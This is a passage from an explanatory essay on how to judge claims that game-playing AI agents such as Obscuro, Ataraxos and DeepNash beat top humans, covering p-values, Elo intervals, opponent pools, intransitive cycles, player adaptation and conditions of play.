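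The chess result was even weaker evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Only three games had a winner, and if the players were equal, Deep Blue would win at least two of those three half the time, so p is 0.5. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was a milestone for chess programs, but the score was hardly evidence that it was the better player. The programs' continued improvement settled the question. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, at about 2,800 and the best program at about 3,400, a gap that gives the program an expected score of 97%. The gap is uncertain because programs mostly play each other, but it would have to be wrong by several hundred points for Carlsen to be the stronger player.

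### Obscuro in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports a 20-game match between the program Obscuro and the top player on chess.com's blitz list for this variant, who was rated 2318. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight.

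Obscuro won 16–4. If each player were equally likely to win each game, Obscuro would do at least this well with probability 6,196/1,048,576, or 0.0059. Doubling this one-sided p-value gives the two-sided value of 0.0118 that Zhang and Sandholm report. A score of 80% corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log10(4), or 241 points.

The exact 95% interval comes from the same counting. Its lower end is the true win rate at which 16 or more wins would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which 16 or fewer would. These rates are 56.3% and 94.3%, or about 11 and 19 wins in 20 games, and they convert to Elo leads of 44 and 487 points. The match therefore established that Obscuro was ahead of this person but left the size of its lead uncertain.

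Even the first conclusion depends on the games being independent. If results on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the human was tired or in poor form, Obscuro's lead would fall from 2.7 standard errors to 1.9, just short of significance. Spreading the match over more days would reduce this effect.

Obscuro also played people rated from 1450 to 2006 and won 97 games out of 100. This result adds little to the comparison with the best human, because a player rated 2318 should also score about 97% against an opponent rated 1728, the middle of that range. The games do show that Obscuro has no weakness that ordinary players can easily find. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games because of disconnections, opponents who left early and opponents who clearly lost on purpose. Counting all 17 as losses would still leave Obscuro with 83%.

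Zhang and Sandholm conclude from the match that Obscuro is superhuman. They also say their experiments "conclusively demonstrate" that it is stronger than any other current player, human or artificial. There is good evidence that it was stronger than one leading human in fast games. In making the broader claim, they assume that nobody else would have done better, but chess.com listed 19,150 active players of this variant in April 2025.

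### Ataraxos in Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the opponent's flag. According to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), *Nature* published the work on the program Ataraxos on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos's opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings.

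*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series in which Ataraxos had 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. If both players had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that had a winner, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been 17 in 65,536, a one-sided p-value of 0.00026.

With draws counted as half points, Ataraxos scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of 301 Elo points. Converting each end of the interval for that score gives a range of very roughly 170 to 620 points. Sokota and colleagues also consider Elo a flawed measure for Stratego. Strong players have to randomise their moves to stay unpredictable, which can make the gap between two of them smaller than their results against a third player would suggest.

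The design gave Niemeijer several advantages. The games were spread over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so a weakness he found in one game would remain in the next. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

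A few weeks later, in August 2025, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games at the Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing two. The games were not part of the championship, and anyone attending could play, so the 95% score is an average over people of very different strengths. It is useful mainly as evidence that the program's success did not depend on Niemeijer's style.

### Four series of Barrage Stratego

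Barrage is a faster variant with eight pieces a side and more luck. Sokota and colleagues arranged 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. They first used a simpler version of the program that chose its moves without searching ahead, then played Niemeijer again with the full version.

| Opponent and world rank | Version | Wins, losses, draws | Elo lead | One-sided p |
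|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, 4th | No search | 29–17–4 | 85 | 0.052 |
| Sébastien Crot, 3rd | No search | 36–12–2 | 182 | 0.0004 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | No search | 26–21–3 | 35 | 0.28 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | With search | 31–14–5 | 123 | 0.008 |

Ataraxos won all four series, but only two of the wins are statistically significant on their own. Pooling the four series gives 122 wins to 64 losses and a p-value below 0.000013, the figure Sokota and colleagues report. Like the pooled Generals.io result, this total doesn't show that the program was better than each player, and it also combines games from two versions of the program.

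The fourth series is the most convincing. Sokota and colleagues chose Niemeijer because he had lost to the simpler version by the smallest margin, which made him the opponent most likely to beat the full version. He had also had 50 games to study a program with the same starting set-ups and a similar style. Choosing the hardest opponent in this way makes a false claim of superiority less likely.

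### What happens when the human adapts

The binomial test assumes that games are independent and that a player has the same chance of winning each one. Sokota and colleagues caution that their results were "far from independently and identically distributed" because people change their play from game to game. They give the p-values only as what the test would yield if the games had been independent.

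Adaptation doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, however. If Ataraxos had at most an even chance in every game with a winner, whatever had happened in the earlier ones, the probability of 15 or more wins in 16 such games would still be at most 17/65,536. The result is therefore strong evidence that Ataraxos had the better chance in at least some of the games, even if Niemeijer was learning throughout.

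The estimate of the lead is affected more, because it averages over the whole series. Suppose an agent starts with a 90% chance of winning each game, and that chance falls steadily to 50% by game 20 as the human learns. The agent can expect to win 14–6, which suggests a lead of 147 points, although the two are level by the end. It would also have about a 40% chance of winning at least 15 games and passing the test. Researchers can check whether the human was catching up by comparing the early games with the late ones.

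In the Stratego series, this concern is minor. Ataraxos dropped three points in 20 games, one for the loss and half a point for each draw. Even if it dropped them all in the second half, it scored at least 7 out of 10 in those games. Obscuro's totals leave more room for doubt, because four losses on the second day would have made that day's score 6–4. Readers can check this from the order of the games, which both teams have published. Sokota and colleagues published theirs in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

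The human's adaptation usually works against a fixed agent, so a win by the agent despite it is more impressive. But results can also depend on each other in ways that favour the agent. A person who has lost six games in a row may get discouraged or start taking desperate risks. The test can't distinguish such a slump from a real difference in strength, but scheduling days off makes a slump less likely.

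### DeepNash's third place

Before Ataraxos, the best-known Stratego program was DeepNash, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its ladder result looked stronger than it was. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the site Gravon over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42. This gave it a rating of 1799 on the site's list for that year and 1778 on the all-time list, third on both. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash was among the three highest-rated players in Gravon's history and described Gravon as the largest site for online Stratego.

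Sokota and colleagues nevertheless write that human players "have remained superior" in Stratego until their own program. This is compatible with DeepNash's record. Winning 84% of 50 games is a lead of 288 Elo points over the people it played, with a 95% interval from 155 to 445 if the other eight games were losses. DeepNash was clearly much better than these opponents, but its record against them doesn't show how good they were.

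DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were not very good by the standards of top players, according to Sokota and colleagues. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also had less reason and less opportunity to beat DeepNash than Niemeijer did later. They did not know that they were in an official evaluation, that they were playing a bot or that the bot's strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it again.

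More games on Gravon would have made DeepNash's rating more precise but would not have solved any of these problems. DeepNash faced stronger players at the 2023 world championship, where it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Niemeijer. A 19–9 record has a one-sided p of 0.044, so DeepNash was probably better than its average opponent there, but its losses to the leading players are evidence against it being better than the best.

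Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the question, since they can claim the first superhuman result in Stratego only if DeepNash had not achieved one. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Still, DeepNash's own paper claims only a "human expert level", and the Gravon results support that claim much better than they would a superhuman one.

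### Can one opponent stand for the best humans?

Whether a short match can settle the question depends first on how the researchers chose the opponent. Lee Sedol was a great player, but Ke Jie had held first place in a leading world ranking since late 2014, so even a clear win over Lee would have left the strongest human untested. Obscuro's opponent led a rating list on one day in August 2024, perhaps partly by luck, and another player may have been stronger. Niemeijer is a safer choice because luck is unlikely to explain a 600-week streak and four world championships.

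The opponent must also have a reason to play at full strength. Lee received $150,000 for his five games and another $20,000 for the one he won. Niemeijer received a fee for his 20 games and a $300 bonus based on his results. The bonus was modest for that many games, but it rewarded what the researchers were measuring, which paying only for attendance would not have done, and his reputation was also at stake. Someone playing an anonymous game on a website may care very little about the result.

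Fatigue and preparation are harder to judge because they are part of the contest. A person may play worse by the tenth game of the day, while a program will not. A tired opponent is fair if the claim is that the agent would win a long session, but the schedule should allow for rest if the claim is that it plays better than humans at their best. The three weeks for Ataraxos allowed for this. The human should also get to see the agent's earlier games, since top players normally prepare for each other. AlphaGo's match with Lee fitted five games into a week, which left little time for such preparation.

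Several opponents are better than one, even if the total number of games stays the same. An agent will do better against some players' styles than others, which a single rating can't capture. Suppose the agent's lead over equally strong humans varies with a standard deviation of 100 points. After 100 games against one of them, the estimate of its average lead has a standard error of √(100² + 34.7²), or 106 points, and more games against that player could never bring the error below 100. With 20 games against each of five players, the error is √(100²/5 + 34.7²), or 57 points.

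Twenty games against each player are too few, however, to show that the agent beats all of them. If its true lead over each player is 200 points, it has a 66% chance of a significant result in any one match but only a 12% chance of significant results in all five. Researchers with a limited budget therefore have to choose which claim to test. For Barrage, Sokota and colleagues chose long series against a few leading players, which was sensible in a game with so much luck, but the world's second-ranked player was not among them.

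## Which errors remain however many games are played?

Playing more games reduces chance error, which comes from lucky and unlucky results, but not systematic error, which pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. For example, if an agent always has the white pieces in chess, its rating will be too high by the same amount after ten million games as after ten.

Suppose the conditions of a match make an agent look 50 Elo points stronger against a certain human than it really is. The total error is the square root of the two squared errors added together:

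| Games | Chance error | Total error | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 61 | 70% |
| 400 | 17 | 53 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 51 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 50 | 0% |

After 1,000 games, more games hardly help. They narrow the interval, which makes it look more trustworthy even though it almost always misses the true gap.

### The opponents in the pool

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind chess model that plays without searching ahead. It estimates how Stockfish would rate each legal move and picks the best one. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 when it played only humans and 2299 when it played only bots.

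The difference is 596 points, as large as the gap between two players when one scores 97% against the other. With 174 games against humans and 228 against bots, chance error accounts for perhaps 35 to 50 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, but bots play on, and the model sometimes fails to finish a won game. Several moves can all look close to 100% winning, and because the model has no record of its earlier moves, it may switch between plans until it draws or even loses. (They reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.)
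- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The model makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

Ruoss and colleagues did not test these explanations. A mismatch of scales would affect every program equally and would not reflect this model's play, while the other two would mean that the model really does better against humans. If Stockfish also played both groups and its rating rose by about 600 points against humans, the scales would be the likely cause. But they tested only their largest model against humans.

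Comparing a rating earned against humans with one earned against bots can make the weaker player look stronger. The model was rated 2895 against humans, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2713 against bots, so the model seems stronger. But in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among 11 programs, with 400 games per pair, that version of Stockfish was 412 points ahead of the model. Readers could make a similar mistake with *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which lists the 2895 near ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for another program, Leela Chess Zero, that come from games between programs.

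The order can change even between two pools of programs. Leela Chess Zero with search was 147 points ahead of the same Stockfish version in the 11-program tournament, but 93 points behind it among bots on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues give no error margins for the Lichess ratings, but a difference of 240 points is probably too large to be due to chance.

A site's name therefore doesn't identify the pool of opponents. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 for its model, which it says is better than 51% of the site's players. Only 13% of the model's 55 blitz games, or about seven, were against humans, compared with 76% of its games in Horde, a chess variant. The bots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) played no humans, and the weaker versions kept playing the same opponents because few weak bots were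 available.

To learn how an agent does against people, researchers have to test it against many of them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested five chess programs in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 humans. This is a good way to measure average results against Lichess players, but each person played only about three games on average, so few had a chance to learn a program's habits.

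The pool of opponents matters even more in games that require cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues note that DORA, a Diplomacy agent that learned entirely by playing itself, does very well among copies of itself. Among humans, its average score was 13% and it came 32nd of 43. Scores from games among seven copies could not have revealed this weakness, because they average 14.3% however well the copies play.

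DORA had learned ways of cooperating that people don't use. One expert who reviewed its games wrote that it misjudged what humans were likely to do and didn't account for vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. More training of the same kind would not have helped, because agents like DORA moved further from human play as they trained.

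Strong agents can have this problem too. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which two equally well-trained agents could each look very weak among copies of the other because they had learned incompatible ways of playing. Playing 5,000 tournament games instead of 50 would have reduced the error in DORA's score from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the score would still have measured only how DORA does among these humans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore tested their agents first in a varied population of programs and then against people.

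### Cycles and schedules

Suppose an AI agent beats a typical human three times in four, the human beats an otherwise weak player three times in four, and that player has found a trick that beats the agent three times in four. No ranking of the three is correct, but an Elo fit will still produce one if some pairs play more often than others.

A win rate of 75% corresponds to 191 Elo points. If A and C never meet, the fit puts A 191 points above B and B 191 points above C. Other schedules give other orders:

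| Who plays whom | Elo order | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | All level | 0 |
| Only A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 382 |
| Only B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 382 |
| Only C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 382 |
| A–B 45%, B–C 45%, C–A 10% | A, B, C | 196 |

In the last row, the ratings predict that A will score 76% against C, but the true figure is 25%. With 1,000 games for each pair in the second row, A's 382-point lead over C would have a standard error of only 18 points.

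The method of adding up gaps along a chain of opponents comes from Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. If Elo's model were true, the gaps around any circle of players would add up to zero. Here they add up to 573 points. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the gaps around some circle don't add up to zero, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Any one schedule that connects all the players still has a single set of final ratings, and more games bring the estimates closer to it. The ratings alone don't show that another schedule would have produced different ones.

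A schedule can also produce misleading ratings when there is no cycle. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players in a clear order of strength, where each player does at least as well against any opponent as every weaker player does. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games, a true lead of 70 points. But the schedule contains only four pairings, each played equally often: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5.

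Player 3 scores 99% against player 5, so the fit places player 3 798 points above player 5. Player 2 scores 70% against player 4, who scores only 51% against player 5, so the fit places player 2 just 154 points above player 5 and 644 points below player 3. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the bootstrap intervals were far apart but in the wrong order, running from about 726 to 813 points for player 3 and from 125 to 203 for player 2.

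Tang and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears in this kind of pool if opponents are drawn at random. With unlimited games, the Elo order then matches the order by average win rate. That is the true order if stronger players do at least as well as weaker ones against every opponent. If the only guarantee is that a stronger player beats each weaker one more than half the time, random pairing can still give the wrong order.

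Real ladders don't pair players at random, and in most of the data Tang and colleagues studied, strong players met strong opponents more often than chance would produce. The correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.40 in chess and 0.29 in Go. In a tournament, researchers can avoid uneven pairing by having every pair play equally often. On a public ladder, they can publish the results for each pair of leading players, so readers can see whether anyone regularly beats the leader.

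### How badly does the Elo model fit?

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight collections of results. They randomly split each collection in half, estimated ratings from one half, and fitted the model to the other half with and without those ratings as extra information. If a single strength per player fully explained the results, the extra information would improve the fit only by chance. In six of the eight collections, including chess, Go and StarCraft, it improved the fit by more than chance would explain. It did not for the card game Hearthstone or the votes on chatbots, but a separate test for cycles rejected the model in both.

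With 11.6 million chess games, even a tiny misfit is statistically significant, so these rejections don't show how much the misfit matters. Prediction accuracy is a better guide. Tang and colleagues scored predictions with a penalty, where lower is better and always guessing 50% gets 0.693. In StarCraft, Elo scored 0.571, a system that gives each player several numbers scored 0.583, and one that uses only each pair's past record scored 0.675. In Hearthstone, which had only 27 competing deck types and thousands of games for each, Elo scored 0.690, slightly worse than the 0.685 scored by the system with several numbers.

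The penalty combines misfit, which would remain even with the best possible ratings, and learning error, which arises because the ratings must be learned from results. For Elo, Tang and colleagues prove that the average learning error is at most of order √(players/games), so four times as many games halve this limit. Learning error dominates when most players have played little, and the simplest model then predicts best, but misfit dominates once there are enough games. In Go, Elo's close relatives predicted best across all 426,000 players, but the system with several numbers per player overtook Elo when Tang and colleagues kept only 480 very active players.

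The shape of the Elo curve can also be wrong. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg compared Elo's predictions with the results of about 2.1 million games between humans and nearly 100,000 between strong programs. The lower-rated player scored better than Elo predicts in the human games and worse in the program games. By Berg's fitted formula, a 2400-rated human playing White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, would score about 15%. Elo predicts 6%, or 7% with an allowance for playing White. Berg warns that the formula may be less accurate for a rating this extreme.

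The shape of the curve matters for an agent whose games are mostly wins against much weaker players. Its rating will be too low if those games follow the human pattern and too high if they follow the pattern for programs. The shape matters much less in games against opponents of similar strength.

### Players who change

A person can improve during a long series of games against a fixed agent. Suppose a human starts 100 points below the agent and improves steadily to 100 points above it over 400 games. A batch fit of all the games will give them equal ratings, with a standard error of 17 points. If the same improvement were spread over 10,000 games, the standard error would fall to 3.5 points, but the estimate would still be 100 points below the human's final strength.

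Using only the last 100 of the 400 games gives the human an average lead of 75 points. That is only 25 points too low, but the standard error rises to 35. Shortening the period always reduces the systematic error and increases the chance error.

The K-factor in online Elo involves the same trade-off. If a human gains half an Elo point of strength per game while playing correctly rated, equal opponents, their rating lags behind their true strength. At K = 20, each game closes about 2.9% of the gap on average, so the rating settles 0.5/0.029, or about 17 points, too low. The lag is 35 points at K = 10 and only 9 at K = 40, but the permanent noise is greatest at K = 40.

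Tang and colleagues found signs of such changes in chess. They shuffled the games into 100 random orders and calculated online Elo for each. The ratings from the true order clearly differed from those from the shuffled orders, so the players' strengths, the choice of opponents or both had changed over time. They did not estimate how much any player's strength changed.

If everyone else on a ladder improves by 50 points, a frozen agent's rating will drop by about 50 even though it plays as before. This makes a frozen agent useful as a fixed reference for measuring human progress. It also means an agent's first place applies only to the period when it played.

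People may also discover an agent's weaknesses, as Niemeijer had a chance to do over three weeks of Stratego. Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness to their chess model's first five moves to prevent simple exploits, but could not rule out that opponents would find weaknesses through repeated play. A long series like Niemeijer's would be a good test of this.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. If people always play the agent at the end of long sessions, adding sessions only gives a more precise estimate of how they play when tired. Shorter sessions remove this error.

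### The conditions of play

White has an advantage in chess because it moves first. Berg found that in games between humans, White scored 4.1 percentage points per game more than the ratings predict, which is worth about 35 Elo points. In games between programs, the excess was 5.1 percentage points, or 39 Elo points. Adding 35 points to White's rating brought the average error in the human games to zero.

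If an agent had White in every game of a match against a human, its lead would look about 35 points too large. With White in 60% of the games, the error would be about 7 points, because the games as Black would offset most of the advantage. Alternating colours removes the error. Assigning colours at random turns it into chance error, which does shrink with more games. The Diplomacy ratings instead include an estimated correction for each starting country.

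Time limits can change the ranking because programs and people gain different amounts from extra time. The chess network in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, which adjusted its search depth to the time available, reached a Lichess rating 162 points higher in bullet, the fastest format, than in blitz. Its bullet opponents also had less time and may have been different players, so the higher rating doesn't mean that the network played better with less time. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each format, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains, so a claim about rank should name the format.

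According to Straka and colleagues, the Generals.io agent usually needed only 32 milliseconds of the half second allowed for each move. Its human opponents had to look, decide and click within the same half second. The ladder therefore measures strategy and speed together, and only games at a slower pace could separate them.

Disconnections lower the rating of a dominant player most. Suppose an agent loses 2% of its games because its connection fails. If it would otherwise score 80%, its score falls to 78.4%, and its lead over its opponents drops from 241 to 224 Elo points. If it would otherwise score 97%, its lead drops from 604 to 514. Excluding such games can be reasonable if the same rule applies to both sides.

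Duplicate accounts split one person's record into several short ones. A strong player's new account also starts with a rating that is far too low, so its first opponents lose too many points when they are beaten. One person on Generals.io had six accounts. Straka and colleagues merged the confirmed duplicates, but any unknown ones remain on the list.

Knowing that an opponent is a machine may also change how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the agent's seat secret partly because the humans might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate it. In a game with six possible targets, the bot is an obvious choice for players who can't discuss whom to attack. They didn't measure how much the secrecy mattered, but an experiment could do so by revealing the agent's identity in a randomly chosen half of the games.

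### What a rating means

Even with unlimited games, an Elo rating only summarises a player's average results against a particular pool of opponents under particular conditions. Opponents the player faces often count for more in that average than those it faces rarely.

A high rating doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit, because the rating reflects its average results. Suppose an agent's opponents are all as strong as one another, and it scores 90% against everyone except one person, who has found a trick and beats it nine times in ten. If that person plays 2% of the agent's games, its average score falls to 88.4%, and its lead over the pool drops from 382 to 353 Elo points. If everyone learned the trick, the agent would be 382 points below the pool. To measure how exploitable an agent is, researchers have to look for the opponent that does best against it, for example by paying people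 to beat it or by training another program to do so.

A rating also leaves out people who never joined the ladder. Opponents who play on two sites could be used to compare them with the agent, but each site has its own pool and conditions, and the resulting errors carry over to the comparison. The missing players are also probably not a random sample. Berg notes that the top-ranked chess players seldom enter open tournaments, where they could face much lower-rated opponents. They lose many points if they are beaten there, and they have to prepare for people they have not met before. The best humans may have similar reasons to avoid a public ladder.
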